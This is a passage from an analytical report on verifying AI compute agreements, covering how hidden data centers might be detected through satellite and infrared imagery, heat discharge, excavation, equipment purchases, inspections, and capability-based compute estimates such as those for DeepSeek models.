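Both case studies concern sites whose locations were public. Unknown sites are harder to find, and Epoch AI's map gives some idea of how much outsiders have been able to locate. In November 2025 the map covered an estimated 15 percent of the world's AI compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By December 3, 2026, its coverage had reached 46 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent.

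Even the top of that range leaves a fifth of the world's AI compute unaccounted for, or more than 4 million H100e based on the end-2025 total. Most of it is presumably not hidden, since Epoch AI prioritizes large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and many smaller sites attract no publicity.

The map also relies on public leads that a secret program would not provide. Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news, company statements or databases, then uses satellite images to locate it. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county for buildings like ones they knew in Indiana. The Federation of American Scientists considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers without such leads, because many of the buildings look too generic.

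Koopmanschap and Barten argue in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that satellites reliably reveal undisguised facilities above about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100e. A data center of that size needs cooling towers or large chillers but only about 2,000 square meters of floor. Only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building stands out. But a site with 1,000 H100e can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container.

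Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier by Joshua Clymer that recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW. They acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. Searching a country for data centers is also harder than recognizing one in a picture. In a hypothetical country with a million large buildings, a classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the ordinary ones would give analysts about 10,000 false alarms to check.

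Once analysts have found a site, they can estimate its power fairly well. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and measures their fans to estimate cooling capacity. Based on manufacturers' specifications, the true capacity could be twice or half the estimate, but Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated an unrealistic 1.5 GW.

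Estimating compute from power adds another error, because the analyst may not know which chips the site uses. Horinger's Huawei chips provide 81,000 H100e from 170 MW, excluding cooling. Based on the power figures given earlier, Nvidia's GB200s would provide about 220,000 H100e from the same power.

### Getting rid of 100 MW of heat

A state that puts its chips underground removes the building from view, but still has to remove the heat. Take a site that uses 100 MW, enough for about 70,000 H100s with their cooling. Such a cluster could pass 10^26 FLOP in 17 days. The water needed to carry its heat away follows from:

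water flow = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × temperature rise)

Warming a cubic meter of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4.2 million joules. If the water warms by 10 °C, the site needs 100 million ÷ (4.2 million × 10) = 2.4 cubic meters of water per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about 17 minutes. A rise of 5 °C would require twice the flow, and a rise of 20 °C would require half. The table compares this method with other ways to remove the same heat.

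| Where the heat goes | What 100 MW requires | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| Air, through cooling towers | 4 towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, and up to 3,600 cubic meters of water evaporated a day | Fans, vapor and a water supply |
| Air, through ventilation shafts | 8,300 cubic meters of air per second, warmed by 10 °C | Openings with a total area of about 1,700 square meters |
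| River or sea | 2.4 cubic meters of water per second, warmed by 10 °C | An intake and an outlet, which can both be underwater |
| Rock | About 5 million square meters of tunnel wall for a 90-day run | Excavation on an enormous scale |

The number of towers comes from a Google site in Omaha, where Epoch AI estimated that seven towers could remove about 210 MW of heat, almost exactly the capacity given in a permit document. Pipes can carry heat from the chips to towers at a factory or power plant some distance away, where cooling towers would look normal. A large nuclear reactor already discards around 2,000 MW of heat, so a cluster beside it would add only about 5 percent.

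Ventilation shafts are a poor choice because air holds little heat. Even if the air moved at 10 meters per second, twice the speed assumed in the table, the openings would cover more than 800 square meters. Water carrying the same heat at 2 meters per second would fit through a single pipe about 1.2 meters wide.

Rock conducts heat too slowly to cool a large underground data center by itself. In 90 days, heat from a tunnel wall travels only a few meters into the rock. With walls 20 °C warmer than the surrounding rock, a 100 MW site would need more than 150 km of road-sized tunnel to shed its heat into the rock. A cluster of 13,000 H100s, which uses 19 MW, would need about 30 km.

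Rivers and the sea therefore offer the best concealment. A river carrying 100 cubic meters per second would warm by about 0.24 °C once the discharge had mixed in. A stream with a tenth of that flow would warm by 2.4 °C, which anyone with a thermometer could detect by measuring upstream and downstream.

For the sea, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, use a similar formula:

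temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width of the warmed strip × mixing depth)

If 200 MW of heat enters a strip of water 100 meters wide and mixes through the top 10 meters, a current of 0.17 meters per second is enough to keep the temperature rise to 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. Coastal currents are usually faster. In nearly still water, 150 MW could warm the surface by 2.4 °C in summer, so a state hiding a data center would avoid lakes and sheltered bays.

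### What infrared satellites can resolve

Landsat satellites measure surface temperature in squares 100 meters across. The eight fan openings in the cooling-tower example have a combined area of about 190 square meters, or 2 percent of one square. If the openings were 10 °C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise the square's average temperature by about 0.2 °C. Temperature differences between roofs, roads and soil could easily hide this increase.

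HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. Each fan opening would fill about two of its pixels, so analysts could probably distinguish a running cooling tower from an idle one. The Federation of American Scientists expects useful signatures at this resolution but leaves testing to future research. Teague and colleagues add that HotSat-2 measures absolute sea temperature poorly because it lacks the paired infrared channels that other satellites use to correct for water vapor.

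Satellites have tracked warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant up to 100 km from its outlet. But that plant generates about 5,900 MW of electricity and discards roughly twice that much heat, which is over 100 times the heat from the example site. It also releases the water at the surface. A state hiding a data center could release its warm water at depth or mix it with cold water first.

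Infrared images work best once analysts suspect a particular site, and Baker and colleagues expect them to help most when combined with inspections. An unexplained warm outlet beside a supposedly abandoned mine would be a good reason to request an inspection. Finding no heat would be weaker evidence that a site has no data center, since the state might release the heat elsewhere or might not have turned on the chips yet.

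### Spoil, roads, power lines and guards

Excavating an underground data center produces rock that has to be dumped somewhere. A 100 MW site needs 20,000 square meters of floor, at 2,000 square meters for every 10 MW. If the halls were 10 meters high, builders would have to remove 200,000 cubic meters of rock, not counting access tunnels. Rock expands by about half when broken, so hauling it away would take 30,000 trips by trucks that carry 10 cubic meters each. The spoil would cover 10 hectares if spread three meters deep.

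A satellite can easily see a heap of that size, and analysts can use it to estimate how much a state has dug. But digging about 2.5 km of two-lane road tunnel would produce the same volume, and many countries build longer tunnels. A state could dig the halls as part of a highway, hydroelectric or metro project. In an existing mine, it might have to dig very little.

Roads, power lines and guards are similarly ambiguous, because a command bunker or a weapons store has all three. A new high-voltage line is more informative, because stored weapons use little electricity. A large water intake with a warm outlet is more informative still, because it shows that something inside is using a lot of power. The combination would fit a data center, but also some factories. At Fordow, images of the digging did not by themselves establish what the tunnels were for.

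The state could also leave out or hide some features that Epoch AI relies on. Commercial data centers need backup generators because their customers expect uninterrupted service, but a secret training run can do without them by saving its progress regularly and resuming after a power cut. Substations can go indoors or underground. Scher and Thiergart also expect that a state could hide how the cooling equipment at AI data centers differs from that at other data centers.

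Sensors near a suspected site can pick up vibrations from underground fans and compressors. Koopmanschap and Barten think such sensors could help confirm a suspicion but not search a whole country, and note that damping the vibrations could defeat them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents cannot be ruled out, although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

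### What hiding costs

Underground data centers already exist. Lefdal Mine Datacenter in Norway opened in 2017 in a former mineral mine and uses fjord water for cooling. Green Mountain runs another Norwegian site in a former NATO ammunition store. In China's Guizhou province, Tencent built a data center with more than 30,000 square meters of tunnels in a hillside. All three companies advertise their sites, so these examples show that underground data centers can be built but don't show that a state could keep one secret.

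The extra cost of building underground would probably not stop a government. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for construction. At that rate, 100 MW would cost $3.8 billion. If building underground doubled the construction cost, the total would rise by about a third, to $5 billion.

Digging might also take less time than expected. A crew that advances five meters a day through a tunnel with a cross-section of 80 square meters removes 400 cubic meters of rock daily. At that rate, one crew would need about 500 days to excavate the halls, but four could finish in just over four months. An ordinary large data center takes 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, so the digging need not double the schedule. Poor rock or flooding could cause much longer delays. The work would also need miners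 and tunneling engineers in addition to the usual staff, and each crew adds people who know about the site.

Larger halls are harder to cool and access. Technicians also have to reach the racks to make repairs. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training Llama 3.1, and fixing common network faults often requires someone to replug or clean a connector. That is far easier in a mine than on the seabed. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a sealed capsule off Scotland's Orkney Islands for two years, and although they failed at about one-eighth the rate of servers on land, nobody could repair them while the capsule was underwater.

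Teague and colleagues estimate that an underwater cluster with the power of 100,000 H100s would need 75 to 100 capsules of 2 MW each, more than in any independently verified design. A state could install spare connections instead of repairing faults, but it would still face severe added costs and delays. It would also need specialized help that outsiders can monitor. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the power cables such a cluster needs.

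A working underwater cluster would be hard to find. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, but ships and wind farms make the same sound, and a listening device would probably have to be within 5 to 20 km, usually inside the state's territorial waters. Teague and colleagues nevertheless think a state would prefer a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building. The building is the cheapest option and attracts the least attention during construction, but its heat has to leave through the roof or walls.

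### The complex near Beijing

In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex southwest of Beijing. The site covers about 1,500 acres, roughly ten times the area of the Pentagon. US officials believed it would be a wartime command center with deep bunkers, and satellite images showed signs of underground construction.

*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that the complex could conceal an AI data center. It says that a military purpose would explain the guards and secrecy, and that the site is much larger than a data center Meta planned in Louisiana, which it puts at 92 acres. That figure matches the floor area of Meta's buildings, while the land they sit on covers about 2,250 acres, more than the whole Beijing site.

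A command center would also be large and secret and require digging, so these features give almost no reason to prefer the data center explanation. Other evidence could distinguish the two, such as deliveries of AI racks or far more electricity and cooling than a headquarters needs. A large computer room would not be enough, because a command center also needs computers. The reports don't rule out an AI cluster at the complex, but nobody has published evidence of one.

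### Kumchang-ri

A suspected nuclear site in North Korea shows the risk of reading too much into tunnels. In August 1998 The New York Times reported that US intelligence had found a huge underground project at Kumchang-ri, northwest of the Yongbyon nuclear center. Satellites had photographed thousands of people working at the site. US analysts suspected that North Korea was building a secret reactor or a plant to extract plutonium, in breach of a 1994 agreement to freeze its nuclear program.

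North Korea denied this and at first demanded $300 million for a visit. After months of talks, the two governments agreed on access in March 1999, around when the United States promised more food aid. An American team visited that May and found a large complex of empty tunnels. The State Department announced that the site contained no reactor or plutonium plant and was poorly suited to either. A second visit a year later found no sign of change.

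The visits to Kumchang-ri established what was not there, but could not prove what North Korea had intended. A similar dispute over AI might be easier to resolve if inspectors reached the site in time, because they could look for power lines, cooling pipes and racks. But at Kumchang-ri, nine months passed between the first public report and the first visit, enough time for three consecutive 90-day training runs.

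### Parchin

Military bases pose a different problem because states have legitimate secrets there. Parchin, southeast of Tehran, is a large complex for making and testing conventional explosives. In January 2005, Iran let IAEA inspectors choose one of four areas of interest and visit five buildings in it. The inspectors took samples and found no nuclear material. They visited other buildings that November and also found nothing unusual.

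Six years later the agency reported information that Iran had installed a large steel chamber at Parchin for explosive tests related to nuclear weapons. The inspectors had never entered the building that reportedly housed it. Five buildings are a small sample of such a complex. If a base had 200 buildings and one contained a secret cluster, inspectors who picked five at random would have a 2.5 percent chance of choosing the right one.

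The agency asked to see the building in early 2012, and Iran refused, arguing that Parchin was a military site with no nuclear activities. Satellite images then showed workers demolishing nearby structures, removing soil and laying asphalt. Iran allowed access only in September 2015, as part of a wider settlement over its nuclear past. Iranian staff took the samples themselves while the agency watched by camera. The agency's director general then entered the building and found it empty and recently renovated.

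The laboratory found two uranium particles that appeared to have been processed, too few to prove that nuclear material had been used there. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's claim that the building had stored chemicals. But it also concluded that the work since 2012 had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened.

A similar delay would be even more damaging in a search for AI chips. About 80 GB200 racks match the computing power of 13,000 H100s, and about ten trucks could carry the racks away. The heavy power supply and cooling pipes would take longer to remove, so an empty hall might still look suspicious, but inspectors could not tell from it what the chips had computed.

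Inspectors looking for a cluster would need to see less than nuclear inspectors do. They could rule out a large cluster by checking that a room has too little power and cooling for it, without reading documents or looking at screens, so a base could cover weapons and switch off displays before they arrived. But if a military data center had enough power and cooling, inspectors would still have to examine its hardware.

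## Purchases of cooling, power and network equipment

A state with untracked chips still has to buy most of the equipment that powers, cools and connects them. Transformers lower the grid's high voltage, and switchgear distributes the power and cuts it off after a fault. Chillers and liquid-cooling units remove the heat. Network switches link the chips over optical fiber, and a transceiver at each end of a cable converts electrical signals to light and back. Some of this equipment takes years to arrive, so an order for it could reveal a hidden cluster long before the cluster starts running.

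### What a 100 MW cluster needs

Schneider Electric's *EcoStruxure Reference Design 109* is a published plan for a data hall with 48 GB200 NVL72 racks and 48 racks of network equipment. The hall draws up to 10.5 MW, including cooling. Ten such halls would draw 105 MW and hold 34,560 chips. Those chips would have the computing power of about 79,000 H100s and could perform more than 10^26 FLOP in 15 days. Meta runs more chips on the same power by capping how much each one draws.

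| Equipment | Approximate number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Large grid transformers | 2–3 | Enough for 105 MW, plus a spare |
| High-voltage circuit breakers | 5–10 | At least one for each line and transformer |
| Low-voltage switchboards | 60 | 6 per hall |
| Battery units for short outages, 1.5 MW each | 80 | 8 per hall |
| Diesel generators, 2.5 MW each | 42–60 | 42 for the full load, more for redundancy |
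| Liquid-cooling units | 90 | 9 per hall |
| Chillers, about 1 MW each | 30 | 19 MW of heat that leaves the racks as warm air, plus spares |
| Network switches | At least 2,500 | 328 for every 4,608 chips |
| Optical transceivers | Over 100,000 | Both ends of every link, across three layers of switches |
| Fiber cable | Over 1,000 km | 35,000 links to the first switches, at an assumed 30 meters each |

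The first two rows are rough estimates because they depend on the local grid. The generator size is the average in Virginia's data center permits, according to Sierra Club's *Amazon's Secret Coal Plant in Northern Virginia* (2026). The switch count scales up a Cisco design for 4,608 of Nvidia's newer GB300 chips. The simplest version of that design has one 400-gigabit port per chip, which yields the 35,000 links.

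A site without a grid connection would also need its own power plant. S&P Global reports that a contractor planned to use 33 gas generators to supply 90 MW to a data center in Georgia. Supplying 105 MW would take 39 generators of that size, though a few large turbines could also provide it.

### Delivery times

Heavy electrical equipment takes the longest to arrive. *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that the wait for a transformer in the United States has grown from about six months to more than two years within four years. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that found average waits of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for the largest, which connect power plants to the grid. *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid* (Dunlop, 2026) cites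 an estimate of up to four years.

Other parts can delay a project just as long. *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (Patel, 2026) reports a two-year wait for bushings, the insulated sleeves that carry current into a transformer. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber et al., 2026) describes backlogs of several years for high-voltage breakers and quoted waits of four to seven years for gas turbines.

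With an average wait, a state that ordered a large transformer in December 2026 would receive it in mid-2029. A verifier who could read the manufacturer's order book would therefore have more than two years to ask what the transformer was for, whereas the training run would last 15 days.

The shortage also makes unusual orders harder to spot. US demand for substation transformers rose 116 percent between 2019 and 2025, according to figures cited by Dunlop. A Johns Hopkins University study described by Tuddenham projects that, if demand stays high, the country will be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years. Buyers respond by ordering early, sometimes before they have a site. A government can avoid the wait by taking a transformer from a utility's reserve or reusing the substation of a closed factory.

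Solar panels and batteries are another way to avoid the queue. Newkirk and colleagues calculated that an off-grid solar system supplying direct current would be the cheapest option they modeled in 85 percent of US locations, once they counted the value of computing lost to delays. The share falls to 55 percent if gas equipment arrives faster. But supplying 105 MW day and night would take roughly 500 MW of panels covering about 10 square kilometers, which would be easy to see in satellite images.

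### Which purchases point to AI

A purchase is informative if few other customers need the item and the builder of an AI cluster cannot easily do without it. The table rates each item on both criteria. The waits of less than two years are approximate.

| Equipment | Makers | Wait | Ordinary uses | Ways to avoid buying it | Value as a sign of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformers and breakers | Many | 2–4 years | Power plants, factories, railways | Reuse an existing substation | Low |
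| Large gas turbines | Three dominate | 4–7 years | Power plants | Use the grid or smaller engines | Low |
| Diesel generators | Several | Often over a year | Hospitals, factories, all data centers | Accept power cuts | Low |
| Chillers | Many | Months | Hospitals, hotels, offices | Cool with river or sea water | Low |
| Liquid-cooling units | Dozens | Months | Supercomputers | Use older, air-cooled chips | High |
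| Fast network switches | Several | Months | Large cloud data centers | Use more of a slower model | Medium |
| Fast transceivers | Dozens | Months | Cloud data centers, telecoms | Use copper for short links | Medium, in bulk |
| Optical fiber | Many | Months | Telecoms | Use copper for short links | Low |

Of this equipment, liquid-cooling units are the most specific to AI clusters and supercomputers. Air alone cannot cool a rack that draws more than about 20 to 30 kW, and such racks are now common in AI clusters (*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, 2026). The AI racks in the Schneider design draw up to 132 kW. An order for 90 liquid-cooling units would fit little other than an AI cluster or a supercomputer.

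A state could avoid this purchase by using older chips. Fans can cool a rack of 16 H100s, which draws less than 20 kW. Matching the example cluster would take about 4,900 of these racks instead of 480, so the state would need a much larger building.

Purchases of network equipment help distinguish AI clusters from other heavy users of electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mines with an estimated combined capacity of 10.3 GW, including sites of up to 500 MW. A mine buys the same transformers and switchgear as an AI cluster but needs only a slow internet connection. A site that received both a 100 MW substation and 100,000 fast transceivers is very unlikely to be a mine, though it could be an ordinary cloud data center.

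An order for a complete power system reveals more than orders for its parts. Siemens, for example, sells factory-built power units for Nvidia's newest racks (Mitchell, 2026, *Siemens unveils AI data centre blueprint with Fluence*). The supplier of such a system would know what the customer was building. A careful state would buy the parts separately, so that each supplier saw only an unremarkable order.

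### Matching deliveries to declared sites

Baker and colleagues suggest that suppliers' public statements and private records could help reveal hidden data centers. They count this among their supplementary methods, which are either narrow in scope or clearly possible to evade. A verifier could make it more systematic by requiring suppliers to report the buyer, quantity and delivery address of every large order, then calculating:

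unexplained units = units delivered − units at declared sites − units at other known users − units in storage

Suppliers' published accounts are far too coarse to reveal undeclared data centers. The US equipment maker Hubbell reported that its sales to data centers had risen more than 80 percent in a year (Penrod, 2026, *Data center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*). An analyst can infer from this figure that the industry is growing, but not that one of the buyers is hiding something.

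National totals have the same weakness as a chip balance. Suppose a country declares 10 GW of AI data centers built to the Schneider design, which would contain about 8,600 liquid-cooling units. A 5 percent allowance for spares and replacements would be 430 units, enough for nearly five hidden clusters of 105 MW. Inspectors would have to follow individual deliveries and check that the equipment was where the supplier had sent it. Otherwise, the operator of a declared site could order extra units and truck them elsewhere.

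Customs records are most precise for power equipment, which is the least useful for identifying a data center. The international customs codes have separate categories for liquid-filled transformers above 10,000 kVA (roughly 10 MW) and for gas turbines above 5 MW. Fast switches and transceivers share a broad category with home routers, and liquid-cooling units for computers have no category of their own. A treaty could add narrower codes, but they would work only if importers described their goods truthfully.

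Tenders and permits list addresses as well as quantities of equipment. A ministry would not advertise a contract for a secret data center, but the local utility might invite bids for the substation that supplies it. In the United States, companies need air-quality permits for diesel generators. According to *American Data Centers* (2025), Business Insider collected these permits from every state and used them to identify 1,240 data centers and their parent companies. The Breathe Project reports that Virginia had permitted more than 10,500 data center generators by the end of 2025.

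Permit records also have gaps. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used* reports that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 10 turbines and 62 backup generators under minor permits. An analyst who searched only for major permits would miss this site. At the Georgia site, the contractor was installing gas generators without a permit, and the data center's developer had already installed 36 diesel generators without one. State regulators issued a stop-work order to the contractor after local activists sent them aerial photographs. A government could exempt a secret site from permits, but equipment without a permit could itself arouse suspicion, as in Georgia.

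Many unexplained orders would be innocent. The oil company Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed an agreement to supply Microsoft with their electricity, according to Global Data Center Hub. During those two years, a verifier comparing orders with declared data centers would have found turbines with no matching site. Chevron could have shown inspectors its plans, but a front company could prepare similar ones. Checking again on delivery would settle most such cases, because the turbines must then be somewhere inspectors can visit.

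Smaller clusters would produce few orders that stand out. A cluster equivalent to 13,000 H100s, built from GB200 racks, would need about 15 liquid-cooling units and 400 switches. It would draw about 17 MW in the Schneider design, which is within the range of an ordinary factory.

### How nuclear suppliers report sales

After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, a group of exporting countries, now called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, agreed on a list of goods made specially for nuclear use. Members sell these goods only under conditions that include IAEA safeguards. In 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the group added a second list of dual-use goods, such as the high-strength steel and precision machines needed to make centrifuges.

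The Additional Protocol requires states to tell the IAEA about exports of the specially made equipment, and the agency can ask the importing state to confirm a delivery. Companies can also volunteer information about suspicious enquiries, such as those from a buyer who cannot explain what a part is for. An enquiry can be useful even if the company refuses the order, because it may reveal what a secret program lacks.

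The controls caught some purchases, but often late. In 1978, Pakistan used intermediaries to buy inverters, which control the speed of centrifuge motors, from a British company, supposedly for a textile mill. Britain restricted further exports after a member of Parliament asked about the sale, but some inverters had already left. Pakistan then imported components to assemble more itself.

Suppliers in countries outside the group were a larger gap. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a network that sold centrifuge technology to Libya and other buyers, and it had parts made by a factory in Malaysia, which did not belong to the group. The factory's owner later said it had believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, acting on American and British intelligence, German and Italian authorities diverted the ship carrying the parts and seized them. Export controls also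 could not catch Iraq's earlier electromagnetic program, because it needed no controlled goods.

Transformers and chillers have thousands of legitimate buyers, many more than the goods on the nuclear lists. A similar list for AI would therefore work best if it were short, limited to liquid-cooling units and perhaps the fastest network equipment. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to buy listed nuclear goods through a channel supervised by the UN Security Council, so buying them any other way was a violation whatever their purpose. An agreement on AI could apply the same rule to large orders of liquid-cooling units.

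### States that can buy at home

The main objection to tracking equipment purchases is that a large industrial state does not need to import the equipment. China makes nearly all of it, and its companies are among the world's largest producers of transformers, optical transceivers and fiber. A Chinese ministry that bought from them would create no customs record, and the government could order the companies to keep the sale out of their reports. The United States depends more on imports, especially for transformers, but it could also buy much of the equipment at home.

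Domestic suppliers still keep accounts and employ people who know where the goods went. Baker and colleagues include suppliers' staff among those who could expose a violation. They also suggest financial audits, which check an organization's payments for inconsistencies. A state could forge the documents, but accountants and managers would then have to keep the secret.

This reply is more convincing once a verifier suspects a particular site or supplier. An employee who knows that 90 cooling units went to a military base may not know that the base should have declared a cluster. Heavy electrical equipment would attract even less attention, since China added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024. Scher and colleagues argue that even classified programs probably obtained their chips through traceable channels at some point. Power and cooling equipment is less likely to have come through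 such channels, since it has many more makers.

An agreement could reduce the advantage of buying at home by requiring states to declare the factories that make liquid-cooling units and fast transceivers, as the Additional Protocol does for centrifuge factories. Inspectors could then compare each factory's output with its reported deliveries and visit a sample of the delivery addresses. They would still miss equipment bought before the agreement. A state could also make liquid-cooling units in an undeclared workshop, since pumps, pipes and heat exchangers are much easier to make than AI chips.

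## Inferring hidden training from what a state's models can do

A verifier can also test a state's finished models instead of looking for hardware. If a model is more capable than the state's declared compute would allow, the state may have trained it on compute it did not declare. The verifier needs only access to the model, not satellite images or purchase records.

### From performance to compute

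The inference depends on how efficiently the developer used its chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* sets out the usual relationship:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Physical compute is the number of FLOP in the training run. Algorithmic efficiency is the extent to which better methods and data have reduced the FLOP needed for a given performance. Two runs with the same effective compute should produce about equally capable models.

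To apply this, the verifier finds an older model with the same test scores and a known training compute, then calculates:

inferred FLOP = FLOP of the older model ÷ efficiency gained since then

If the inferred compute is much larger than any run the state declared, some training may be missing from the declaration. But an error in the verifier's efficiency estimate makes the inferred compute wrong by the same factor. If methods have become ten times as efficient and the verifier assumes three times, the inferred compute will be 3.3 times too high, and an honest state will seem to have hidden 70 percent of its training compute.

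### The dispute over DeepSeek-V3

The best-known argument of this kind concerned DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek (2024) described performance comparable to leading American models and a training cost of only $5.6 million. The size of a training run follows from a standard approximation:

C = 6 × N × D

Training a model takes about 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of 6 comes from each weight taking part in about two operations per token in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

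DeepSeek also reported 2.664 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Dividing the FLOP by those hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip. That is 35 percent of the chip's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or 17 percent in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the work. Both percentages are plausible. A cluster of 2,048 H800s, the size DeepSeek reported, would have needed 54 days for this pretraining.

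The figures are therefore consistent, but most of them come from DeepSeek. Outsiders can count the weights, which the company published, but not the training tokens or the chip-hours. At the 50 percent utilization assumed earlier, the same chip-hours could have produced about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so even if the reported hours are accurate, the run could have been almost three times as large.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and a public controversy began over which chips the company had. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which US rules barred it from buying. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but of several related types. It thought only about 10,000 were H100s and the others included chips Nvidia had designed to comply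 with US export rules.

Much of the disagreement came from comparing one training run with everything the company owned. DeepSeek had said that its cost figure left out earlier research and test runs. At the speed calculated above, 50,000 chips would have finished V3's pretraining in just over two days. V3's performance was compatible with either number of chips, so it could not settle the argument.

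In September 2025, DeepSeek published a paper in Nature that reported that R1's reinforcement learning used 512 H800s and cost $294,000. The company also acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for preparatory work. Unemployment Labs later matched an earlier DeepSeek model to Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes both the H800 and the H100. This evidence is consistent with the 2,048 chips reported for V3, but it does not establish how many chips DeepSeek had in total.

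### The same calculation for DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek (2026) reports that a newer model, V4-Pro, activates 49 billion weights per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. The formula puts its pretraining at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about three times V3's total and just under the European threshold of 10^25. After pretraining, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then combined them into one. The estimate excludes this later work, which may have taken the total past the threshold.

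DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting outperformed GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning tests and trailed the best models by about three to six months. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, almost seven times V4-Pro's pretraining compute. This gap would look suspicious if efficiency improved too little in the roughly nine months between GPT-5 and V4-Pro to explain it.

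| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Gain over nine months | FLOP needed to match GPT-5 | Compared with V4-Pro's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.9 × 10^25 | 3 times as much |
| 10-fold | 5.6-fold | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.2 times as much |
| 20-fold | 9.5-fold | 7.0 × 10^24 | 0.7 times as much |

A verifier who assumed threefold progress would suspect about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of unreported training, enough to run 2,500 H100s for 90 days, while one who assumed tenfold progress would suspect almost none. Both assumptions have support in current research.

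Unemployment Labs matched V4 and other models to export-restricted Blackwell chips, which DeepSeek may have rented abroad. V4's test scores gave no indication of this. For the smaller V4-Flash, Unemployment Labs also confirmed the match on a physical Blackwell chip.

### How quickly the estimate loses precision

The threefold rate comes from a study of pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of about tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 50-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models that reached the same capability with less compute, and finds reductions of 2- to 400-fold a year with a median around 10, but it calls this method quite unreliable.

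A state trying to catch up may improve faster still, because it can copy methods the leaders have already found. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model. It finds that the compute required fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, depending on how one combines the data. It forecasts a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2- to 200-fold.

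If the true rate is constant but unknown, the uncertainty compounds:

spread = (fastest plausible rate ÷ slowest plausible rate)^years

The spread is the ratio between the largest and smallest training runs that could explain the same performance.

| Time since the comparison model | Rate of 2–6× a year | Rate of 2–50× a year | Rate of 2–200× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 3.2-fold |
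| 6 months | 1.7-fold | 5-fold | 10-fold |
| 1 year | 3-fold | 25-fold | 100-fold |
| 2 years | 9-fold | 625-fold | 10,000-fold |

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls 2- to 50-fold in a year, a model that matches one trained a year earlier with 10^26 FLOP could have taken anywhere from 2 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A state that declared a run of 10^25 FLOP might be telling the truth or hiding up to four-fifths of the compute. To narrow that range, a verifier needs comparison models that are only a few months old, and someone has to disclose accurate training figures for them.

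Prices suggest similarly fast change. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell 13-fold a year. If training compute fell at that rate, the amount needed for a given score would halve every 3.2 months. A score that seemed to need ten times a model's declared compute would look normal for the declared amount within 11 months.

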